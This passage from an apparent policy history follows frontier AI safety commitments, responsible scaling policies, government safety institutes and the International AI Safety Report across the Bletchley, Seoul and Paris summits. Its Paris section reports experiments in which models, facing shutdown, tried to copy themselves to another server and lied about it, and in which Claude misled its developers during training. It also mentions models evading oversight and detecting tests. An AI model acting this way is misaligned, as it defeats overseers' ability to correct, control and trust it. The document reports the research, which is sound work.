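A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability beyond which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the source of much of this scheme, gives biological weapons as an example. Suppose a company's threshold is a model that could guide would-be terrorists step by step through making such a weapon. If tests show that a model can do this, the company has to make sure no user can get that help from it and nobody can steal the weights and remove the restrictions. If the company cannot prevent the misuse, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft,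 it would have to stop building models with that ability until its security improves.

The Seoul text is less exact. Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it, provided that it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. Companies "should" set the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as civil society and academics take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders take no part. No inspector checks whether companies keep the commitments, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

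### From a proposal by evaluators to an official text

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its proposal for "responsible scaling policies" in September 2023, when it was still a team called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center. A company adopting such a policy would state in advance which abilities it could not yet handle safely, and would stop scaling up if a model acquired them before the company's protections were ready.

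The proposal was meant to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. It offered those who wanted a moratorium a promise to halt when tests found a serious threat, while those who thought the worry premature would lose nothing if the tests found none. METR credited much of the proposal's intellectual content to Paul Christiano, who also advised Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce.

British officials knew of the idea before METR published it, since the September post cites a speech by Michelle Donelan that discussed responsible scaling. Donelan then asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023).

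On the same day, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine safety practices that companies could choose from. Six came from voluntary commitments that many leading companies had made that July. The document put "responsible capability scaling" first, although it was not one of those six. The government stressed that the list was not official policy, but in November Donelan told Parliament that she had been advocating responsible capability scaling, which she called "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

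The same structure appears in all three texts:

| Element | METR, September 2023 | British paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Test results that would make further scaling unsafe | "Risk thresholds" set in advance and tied to testable observations | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable |
| Protections | Measures needed to contain catastrophic risks | Specific safeguards promised at each threshold | Safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds |
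| Evaluation | Procedures to catch early warning signs | Risk assessment before development and release | Risk assessment throughout a model's life |
| Response | Pause until protections improve | Prepare to pause development or release | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy |
| Accountability | Stakeholders can verify compliance and third parties can criticise | Internal governance plus external verification, such as audits | Internal governance, public reporting, outside involvement "if at all" |

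The first four elements stayed almost unchanged, but the fifth, which would have given outsiders a role in checking the companies, lost most of its force.

### Researchers' influence and the companies' share of it

The Seoul commitments are the clearest case of safety researchers' influence on the early summits. METR published its demand well before the governments announced the commitments, the demand reappeared in the official text, and many of the companies then acted on it. Both texts tie a threshold to a halt, which is an unusual promise for a company, so the resemblance goes beyond general words like "safe" or "responsible".

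The ministers' statement of 22 May includes an even more specific phrase that clearly came from safety research. It names "autonomous replication and adaptation" as one way a model might evade human oversight. METR had used this term in 2023 for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. Ministers may not have taken the phrase directly from METR, since companies and government testers were also using it by 2024.

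Attendance had little to do with this. The Alignment Research Center was on the Bletchley list, but the British government had already adopted the idea before that summit opened. METR is not on the Seoul list, yet the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, praising the companies for setting out "red lines". The release also quotes the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another organisation that was at Bletchley but is not on the Seoul list, and it quotes no group that focuses on present harms.

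Companies deserve much of the credit, or the blame, for the commitments. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI adopted its own later that year, and Google DeepMind followed days before the summit. Signing required little new work from these three, because they had already begun doing what they promised. In the same press release, OpenAI's representative presented the commitments as a way to spread practices like the company's existing framework. Governments could also point to these working documents, which made it easier to ask other companies to sign.

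Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, traces the original formulation to METR and its advisers in early 2023. He is METR's policy director and helped to write the proposal, so he has an interest in that account, though the dates support it. He also says METR directly advised many companies on their policies. The researchers and the companies therefore collaborated to some extent, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. METR probably supplied the design, and a few companies showed that it was acceptable to them. The two governments then got others to sign up to it.

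### How many companies kept the promise

Four more companies had joined by February 2025: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that 12 of the 20 companies have published a framework. An earlier version, from before NVIDIA published its framework, implies that 11 had done so around the time of the Paris deadline.

Ten of the original 16 companies have published frameworks for severe risks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu have not. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not produce such a framework, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

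Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had policies, so Seoul added at most seven new frameworks among the first signatories. Some of those might have come anyway, but the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. Painter said on 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris summit opened, that companies had been publishing frameworks over the previous two days and that he expected more the next morning.

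The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, assessed the 16 signatories in February 2025 and concluded that most had not delivered everything they promised. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a repost of the group's press release, names Meta and xAI among them as well as Mistral, so publishing a framework was not enough to meet the commitments.

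The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) supports that finding. It shows which elements appear in each of the 12 published policies, but does not grade how strong they are.

| Element | Policies that include it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
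| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Only six policies, all from the original 16 signatories, contain capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and release: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul text allowed thresholds based on something other than capability, so a policy without a capability threshold is not automatically a breach. A policy without a commitment to halt development is harder to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model "at all" in the extreme case.

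The Seoul promise was mainly about catastrophic risks, but some companies' frameworks also gave weight to other harms. METR notes that Cohere's and NVIDIA's emphasise the risks of particular uses more than catastrophe. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's includes unlawful discrimination at scale. Groups concerned with present harms had long wanted companies to address discrimination.

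Even a complete framework depends on someone checking the tests. Painter worried that companies would release long evaluation reports that no qualified outsider read closely. He also thought it was becoming harder to show that a model was safe by showing that it lacked a dangerous ability. On METR's research tasks, which were meant to take human experts eight hours, models were already doing about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. Once a model passes the hardest available test, the developer has to rely on safeguards instead, which are harder to verify.

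### Changing the promise to pause

The commitments allow companies to revise their approach as the science develops if they explain the changes publicly. Several have done so. By December 2025, Google DeepMind was on the third version of its framework, which covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic, the first of the companies to publish a safety policy, also made the most significant revision. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). METR's comparison used the earlier version, so its count of companies with conditions for halting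 development may now be too high.

The idea included an exception for competition from the beginning. In 2023 METR suggested that a company might continue if other developers' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way to prevent that, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its work was no longer safe. The Seoul text contains no such exception. Its signatories committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. A pause that depends on having a comfortable lead is therefore weaker than what Anthropic signed in Seoul, and would be least likely to apply when competition is closest.

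### The governments' own thresholds

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 countries and the European Union also agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they would identify when a model's abilities could pose severe risks without appropriate mitigation. Examples of such abilities were helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

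The plan gave outsiders an unusually clear chance to contribute. Ministers wanted to develop proposals with companies, civil society and academia, for discussion before the Paris summit. Safety researchers could have commented on the limits before governments fixed them, and groups focused on present harms could have argued for thresholds covering discrimination or surveillance.

The governments' plan to agree on thresholds seems to have produced nothing comparable to the companies' frameworks. The French programme included no follow-up, and governments do not appear to have published any agreed thresholds. The plan named no body to draft them, whereas each company knew it was responsible for its own framework. Governments would also have had to agree on common thresholds, which is harder than asking 16 companies to set their own.

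### A network of AI safety institutes

The leaders' group made more progress on testing. The same ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems and study their risks. The institutes would try to make their methods compatible so they could build on one another's work. Britain and the United States had announced the first two institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, Japan had set one up in February 2024, and South Korea and Canada had announced theirs by the Seoul summit.

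Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace these institutes to the British taskforce of 2023 and count seven jurisdictions that had one by October 2024. Their resources varied widely. Britain had committed about £100 million until 2030, while the American institute had $10 million for 2024–25. The first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had no regulatory powers.

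Safety researchers gained more from the AI safety institutes than from invitations to the summits. Britain's institute had hired dozens of researchers, including some of the best-known specialists in AI safety, who could now produce official evidence as government employees. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, saw the network of institutes as the beginning of an international agency that could monitor governments' control of frontier AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. That was a proposal for the distant future, and the Seoul statement created no body with such authority.

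Groups concerned with AI's present harms had less reason to be pleased. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the institutes specialised too narrowly in advanced models and could neglect fairness and bias. They also report concern that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might compromise their impartiality.

### Companies writing their own rules

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which was on the Seoul guest list, published its objections a few days before the summit. Britain's AI Safety Institute could test a model only if the company agreed. According to Computer Weekly, the Ada Lovelace Institute thought this dependence affected the tests themselves as well as access to the models. Many evaluators had told it that existing methods suited companies better than the public or regulators. Companies had a commercial reason to look for faults that would embarrass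 them, but less reason to look for faults that might do more damage to society.

The same objection applies to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A company chooses its thresholds, designs most of the tests, judges the results and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. It can also rewrite the policy if it dislikes the outcome. The 2023 open letter to Sunak complained that the companies building the systems were also shaping the rules, and in Seoul governments formally asked those companies to shape them.

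Several supporters of the commitments accepted much of this. METR had written in 2023 that it expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. Bengio welcomed the Seoul announcement but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. The supporters argued for starting with voluntary policies because companies could try them quickly, outsiders could compare and criticise them, and legislators could later use whatever worked. The danger was that governments would treat the promises as a reason to delay legislation.

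So far, some evidence from outside the summits supports the more hopeful view. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. METR compares both with the voluntary policies, and the similarities are obvious. But neither fully answers the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection, because the developer still decides where the thresholds lie.

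## The International AI Safety Report: researchers with an official mandate

At the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce the scientific report now called the *International AI Safety Report*. His team has published an edition before every summit since, and two shorter updates between Paris and New Delhi. The team never had to compete for a seat or speaking time, so the report is a good test of whether expert advice influences governments when experts already have access.

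### A British project with foreign backing

Sunak proposed the report in the week before Bletchley. In the UK government (2023) transcript of his summit speech, he says that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, inspired the idea and that "the whole international community" had agreed to it. The official statement of the same day, the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), described a more modest arrangement in which the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support the report, while Britain appointed the chair and provided the secretariat. An account to UK Parliament likewise said that the other countries "welcomed the UK's initiative". Later editions refer to a mandate from world leaders, but welcoming the report did not commit governments to act on its findings.

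The statement also set limits before Bengio had appointed any writers. The report would cover frontier AI, summarise existing research rather than produce its own, come out before the next summit and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

### Who could change the text

Under the rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio had the final say over the report's scope, writers and wording. Each country at Bletchley, and the UN, could nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which would meet at least twice per report and comment on drafts. If the panel could not agree, Bengio would decide, and no government could veto the wording. Anyone who still objected could have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

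The IPCC works differently, since governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal on a University of Oxford website for a separate UN panel on AI, would have let an advisory council change a report's language by a two-thirds vote to "encourage political buy-in". Governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved. Bengio's writers can publish findings that some governments dislike, but those governments are free to ignore the findings.

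The panel had many officials as well as scientists. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes France's national coordinator for AI, a director general from the Turkish industry ministry and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. The panel had little power over the text, but its members were expected to promote the findings in their own countries, which gave the writers a way to reach national governments.

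Britain had more practical influence than other countries. Its AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ran the secretariat with help from Mila. The secretariat advised Bengio on whom to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Bengio wrote that the government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". In January 2025, the UK government (2025) said it would keep providing the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term international home for the report.

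Bengio chose some contributors who focus on AI's present harms and others who focus on its future ones. The 16 writers of the interim report included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, Theodora Skeadas of Humane Intelligence, and Deborah Raji of Mozilla, who is known for her work on biased algorithms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of catastrophe, has been a senior adviser to every edition. The balance among the writers had shifted by 2026, when the writing group included people from Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but no longer had anyone from Mozilla or Humane Intelligence.

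Outside organisations had a smaller role, as reviewers. Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest and took comments from only a few British organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. For the first full report, 19 civil society bodies and 14 companies reviewed the text. The second had 30 reviewers from civil society and 18 from industry. The civil society group included NASSCOM, a trade association for Indian technology companies. Neither full report lists a trade union among its reviewers.

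### How the writers handled disagreement

Only one panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, had objections noted in the interim report's "Differing views" section. He thought the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted future editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, the range of possible regulation, and the use of human rights assessments before deployment. He called the absence of rights assessments a significant omission. The first full report has no section for differing views, though the rules also allowed members to put dissent in footnotes.

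When experts disagreed about the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) usually described the range of opinion rather than trying to settle on a middle position. For example, it recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This accurately describes a divided field, but it also means ministers can cite the same paragraph to justify either acting or waiting.

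### What the three editions found

Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition, worked with 75 experts. The January 2025 edition had 96 and the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had more than 100. Their conclusions about the most severe risks changed as follows:

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
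|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI-enabled attacks could emerge, but experts dispute how likely they are | In some tests a model planned weapons production better than experts with internet access; one company raised its risk rating from low to medium | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices |
| Cyberattacks | AI-enabled hacking could emerge as a large-scale risk | Models handled tasks of low and medium difficulty and, with human help, found an unknown flaw in widely used software | An AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software in one competition; criminals and state-linked groups were using AI |
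| Loss of control | Could emerge; no consensus on how likely or when | Broad agreement that existing systems could not cause it | Existing systems still could not cause it, but more of them could tell a test from real use |

The evidence on misuse became more concrete with each edition, while loss of control remained a possibility for the future. The 2026 finding about tests matters for every risk in the table, because if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, developers may release it without finding a dangerous ability.

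None of the editions found a dependable technical solution to AI safety. The interim report concluded that no existing method could give a quantitative guarantee of safety. In January 2025, Bengio's team described an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose measures that prove useless, while those that wait for proof may be too late to prevent harm.

The team's own schedule was part of that problem. The team finished writing the first full report on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI released early results showing that its o3 model had passed a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many others had thought out of reach. Bengio had to add a note telling readers that AI had become more capable since the report was written.

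The team published two updates in autumn 2025 to keep up with developments. The October supplement to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covered progress in models that reason step by step and new evidence that such systems are hard to monitor and control. In November, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and companies' risk management. According to DFKI, the German research centre whose chief executive sits on the panel, the November update also outlined the weaknesses that remained. No summit met that autumn, so governments had no declaration to sign in response, but the report's February 2026 edition took up both subjects again.

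### What the summits did with them

The interim report came out days before the Seoul summit, with forewords by the British and South Korean technology ministers. In Seoul, governments "resolved to support future reports on AI risk", according to the UK government, and looked forward to the next edition. This pledge did not require anyone to act on the research.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement shares some concerns with the interim report, including biological weapons and systems that escape human oversight. This is weak evidence of influence, because both were on the Bletchley agenda before Britain commissioned any report. The ministers also planned to set shared risk thresholds, which the science did not yet support. Eight months later, Bengio's team still listed sensible thresholds as a question researchers needed to make progress on, which may help explain why the governments' thresholds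 never appeared.

The first full report was published on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. Clara Chappaz, the French AI minister, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, wrote a joint foreword calling AI the "defining opportunity of our generation". The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that all EU member states had voted to endorse the summit statement by 6 February. The version circulated the next day, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had only a minor change to the title. The report's late publication limited its chances of influencing the summit, but that doesn't fully excuse governments, whose nominees had seen drafts months earlier.

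The two texts treated open models very differently. The Paris statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists "solutions - focusing on open AI models" among its main principles. The International AI Safety Report had also described benefits of releasing a model's weights, including for safety research, but had warned, as a Bletchley roundtable did, that nobody can recall them afterwards.

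New Delhi is the clearest test, because both the declaration and a late draft are public. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had written that the summit would "showcase" the second report. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, praised the report's practical approaches in his own foreword, naming model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments. None of these appears in the declaration from the summit, which his government hosted. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) never mentions the report or uses the words "safety" or "risk". It recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and says only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

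The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, is nearly identical to the final version apart from the list of endorsers and small corrections to the language. The International AI Safety Report had come out a week earlier, on 3 February. Any government that wanted the report's findings in the declaration would have had to raise them earlier or reopen an almost finished text.

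The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration but did not back the report. A Commerce Department official had been on the panel in 2025, and Bengio said the US government commented on earlier drafts of the second edition before declining to support the final version. It's unclear whether it objected to the findings or was withdrawing from international projects generally.

Governments could welcome the report without letting it affect their declarations because they had kept the two processes separate. Bengio decided what the report contained, so ministers were not responsible for its conclusions, and it made no recommendations for them to accept or reject. The host still chose the summit's theme, and officials could praise the report in a foreword while negotiating a declaration on a different subject.

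### Influence outside the summits

The report's influence is easier to trace in policy work that summit hosts did not control. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom, cites the International AI Safety Report, and California legislators drew on the academics' advice when they wrote Senate Bill 53. Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's lead writers, has worked on all three editions of Bengio's report.

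Two of the people behind the report also helped write the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the working groups that drafted it, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's first two editions, was a vice-chair of the same group. It is hard to tell how much the report itself contributed in either place, since these researchers would probably have given similar advice without it. But the mandate from Bletchley gave them official standing and a ready summary of the evidence.

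### Criticism of its subject and its neutrality

Seoighe's complaint about tone resembles the 2023 open letter's criticism of the Bletchley agenda, that speculation about the future crowds out known harms. This criticism does not fit the first full report well. The report lists scams, sexual deepfakes, biased outputs and privacy violations as established harms before discussing any catastrophe. It also has separate chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the market power of a few companies.

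The criticism applies more strongly to the second edition, which Bengio and his colleagues narrowed to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI's abilities. They dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, but kept deepfakes and effects on jobs. Bengio said they had consulted extensively and wanted to complement other work, particularly that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. They also argued that policymakers most need help where the evidence is thinnest, and acknowledged that the evidence for some of the risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

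This is a reasonable division of labour if the UN panel covers the subjects that Bengio's team dropped. Even so, present-harms groups lost several chapters in the only scientific report that the summits had commissioned. The narrower scope also shifted the report further towards frontier risks just as the summits were turning to access and economic growth, so by New Delhi ministers had an easy reason to treat it as outside the summit's subject.

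Seoighe objected to the ban on recommendations and wanted the writers to discuss regulation that could reduce the risks to society, which they could have done without endorsing any of it. DSIT, the British technology department, has defended the restriction by describing the report as a "scientific evidence base" for policymakers around the world. Bengio's team gave a better reason in January 2025, which was that good policy has to weigh benefits as well as risks, and the report did not assess the benefits. Neutrality probably also made it easier for governments as far apart as China and the United States to nominate panel members.

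The report has not always been strictly neutral, though. Its interim version concluded that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need" to build consensus and spend money on understanding and addressing the risks, which is a mild recommendation to governments.

### The Singapore Consensus

After Paris, researchers also sought agreement among themselves on the narrower question of what to study. On 26 April 2025 the Singaporean government convened more than 100 participants from 11 countries, while many AI scientists were in the city for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The planning committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part alongside academics and staff of government safety institutes.

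The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, appeared on 8 May. Its signatories were individual contributors, so it did not commit their governments or employers to anything. The authors built on Bengio's January report and divided safety research into three areas:

- Assessment: measuring what AI systems can do and how likely they are to cause harm.
- Development: specifying how a system should behave, building it to behave that way and checking that it does.
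- Control: monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

The contributors meant these to work as layers, so that monitoring might catch a danger that testing missed. They also argued that rival companies and countries could share some of this research, such as methods for verifying claims about a system, because all would benefit.

American and Chinese scientists could agree on this list without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether governments should restrict it. The January report had already found broad agreement that researchers needed better ways to assess risks, understand how models work internally and make them behave reliably. The Singapore Consensus showed that people working for competing companies and governments also agreed. But it came with no budget or deadline, and the companies and governments that employ most of the contributors still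 decide how much of the research gets done.

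## Paris 2025: a much larger summit with less about severe risk

The French government published totals for the Paris summit but does not appear to have published the names of the people or organisations it invited. The French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a memo from three months after the summit, counts 28 heads of state and government, 468 business leaders and 500 representatives of civil society organisations, or 996 people in total. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*, on a United Nations website, gives a similar figure of "almost 1000 attendees" for the first day. The ministry listed no category for lower-ranking ministers, officials or university researchers, so it either didn't count them or counted some of them as civil society.

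Either way, civil society had a much larger presence than before. If each organisation sent two or three people to Paris, about 200 civil society representatives attended, more than four times as many as at Bletchley.

The names of participants have to come from people who were there. *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by the New Zealand computer scientist Knott, gives the longest list. It includes Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of advanced AI. It also includes Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation and Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation, all from groups concerned with present harms. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, Kak and Myers West report that they attended as delegates from the AI Now Institute. ADAPT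 (2025), an Irish research centre, reports that Abeba Birhane, who heads its AI Accountability Lab, also took part.

Trade unions, absent from both earlier guest lists, also attended. Knott names Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation and mentions the European Trade Union Confederation. Both federations had signed the 2023 open letter to Sunak.

These accounts are too patchy to show the balance between the two groups. Knott's list is one person's record, and he counts 60 heads of state while the ministry counts 28. People writing about a summit also tend to mention guests readers will recognise, so most of the 500 civil society representatives remain unidentified.

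Many guests saw little of the leaders. Knott describes the main summit as two completely different events: a meeting of government leaders with company bosses and well-known researchers, and a "rather cheesy media event" in a huge exhibition centre. In *The Paris AI Action Summit*, Wright describes being invited, as head of the Scottish AI Alliance, to the first day of the summit. The heads of government held their plenary on the second day.

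### How France prepared the agenda

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, put Anne Bouverot in charge of the preparations in early 2024. Bouverot had a doctorate in AI and had run the international association of mobile operators and a French facial recognition company. She had also co-founded a non-profit that promotes responsible AI. Five other envoys each led one theme, according to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

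| Theme | Envoy | Participants reported | Main result planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people | A fund and incubator for openly available tools and data |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives | A network of bodies monitoring AI's effects on jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | More than 150 organisations consulted on sustainable AI | Wider adoption, with attention to copyright and energy use |
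| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Over 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and 30 companies | Technical tools and common standards |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | 70 partners | A survey of who governs AI and what is missing |

The press kit reports more than 700 participants, while the French Foreign Ministry reports more than 800. More than 500 organisations attended the five meetings that the organisers held for civil society, and a steering committee of governments, institutions and outside representatives met five times. Outsiders therefore had months to contribute, whereas most of Britain's consultation in 2023 took place in the few weeks before Bletchley.

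They contributed within themes that the French presidency had framed, under envoys it had chosen. The press kit doesn't name the members of each group, but refers readers to the summit's website for them. It also doesn't record what any participant proposed or which proposals the envoys rejected. The figures are therefore weak evidence that participants had influence, though they are good evidence of access.

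Safety came under trust, one of the summit's five themes. The group planned to work on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use and the manipulation of information. It also planned to work on discrimination, so people concerned with severe risks and people concerned with present harms shared a theme, with sessions running in parallel. Misuse, one of the two main dangers discussed at Bletchley, stayed on the agenda, but the press kit's description of the theme doesn't mention the other, loss of control.

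### Bouverot's reasons for leaving out loss of control

In an interview shortly before the summit, Bouverot said there was "no evidence of that risk today". She said Bletchley came out of "a bit of a science fiction moment", when tools like ChatGPT were new and had captured the public's imagination. She said France could not solve everything and wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. She also thought companies had already made plenty of safety commitments. The Paris summit would try to make those compatible with one another and with existing regulation rather than ask for new ones.

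*Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, objected that the evidence was growing. Two experiments from December 2024 are examples of the evidence in dispute. In one, Apollo Research put several models in a fictional scenario in which they faced being shut down. Some, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked why. In the other, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research found that a version of Claude strategically misled its developers during training.

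Neither experiment showed that a model could escape human control. The copying attempts failed, and the researchers had designed the situations to see what the models would do. Bouverot's claim about "today" was also close to what Bengio's January 2025 report had found about existing systems. But experts disagreed about future systems, and her approach gave governments no reason to prepare for a danger until the experts agreed.

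Bengio argued for the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a severe enough danger before scientists agree on how likely it is. He supported France's interest in spreading the benefits of AI more widely, but did not think this required dropping severe risks from the agenda. He and Bouverot disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, so they could accept the same experimental results and still want different agendas.

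Critics suspected an industrial motive as well. The French government and Mistral, France's leading AI company, had both lobbied for softer European rules. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, thought the hosts were turning a safety summit into "a French industry fair". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* pointed out that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had co-founded Mistral. Bouverot may still have been sincere, even if doubting the risk also benefited France.

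### Where researchers discussed safety

The official week began with a two-day science conference on 6 and 7 February. It had 94 speakers and more than 3,800 attendees, and Bouverot helped to open it, according to IP Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit*. It included discussion of how to make AI models robust and responsible, but Knott thought opponents of regulation were more prominent there than at other events. One of the speakers, Yann LeCun of Meta, called AI regulation "medieval".

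The press kit described the 10 February sessions at the Grand Palais as "focused largely on solutions offered by artificial intelligence". Fei-Fei Li of Stanford gave the opening keynote. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) summarises her view that policy should be pragmatic and start from "science, not science fiction".

Much of the discussion of severe risk took place outside the summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* is a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended. He writes that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations in hotels around the city on emerging security threats and company safety frameworks. At the summit, Bengio's report was discussed in "a back room". Only ten days earlier, *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*, a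 briefing for the Future of Life Institute (Bello, 2025), had listed the report among the summit's expected deliverables.

Bengio also presented it at side events. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique ran one on the evening of 11 February with Microsoft, a law firm and an industry group. The programme, *AI Evaluation and Learning from High Stakes Industries and Technologies*, allotted him ten minutes, the same as the former French prime minister who spoke before him.

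The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris during the same period. Knott's notes suggest that it gave safety researchers a forum that the official programme did not. Tegmark argued there that people can have AI for medicine and other useful purposes without building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that surpasses humans at most tasks. He said that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that governments should therefore regulate it like drugs, which companies must show are safe before selling.

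IASEAI also invited speakers with other concerns. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that AI's main problems are social and political, because companies' interests differ from society's. Kate Crawford, a researcher on AI's social and environmental effects, warned that more efficient models may increase total energy use by encouraging more use. She wanted regulators to require companies to fully disclose their energy sources and emissions. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, told Stanford HAI that safety discussions at the side events had seriously addressed present-day harms.

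Chinese researchers organised their own event through the China AI Development and Safety Organisation, which Knott describes as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Tegmark called for more cooperation between China and the United States. Knott describes Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner from Tsinghua University, as "serious about studying and mitigating hazards".

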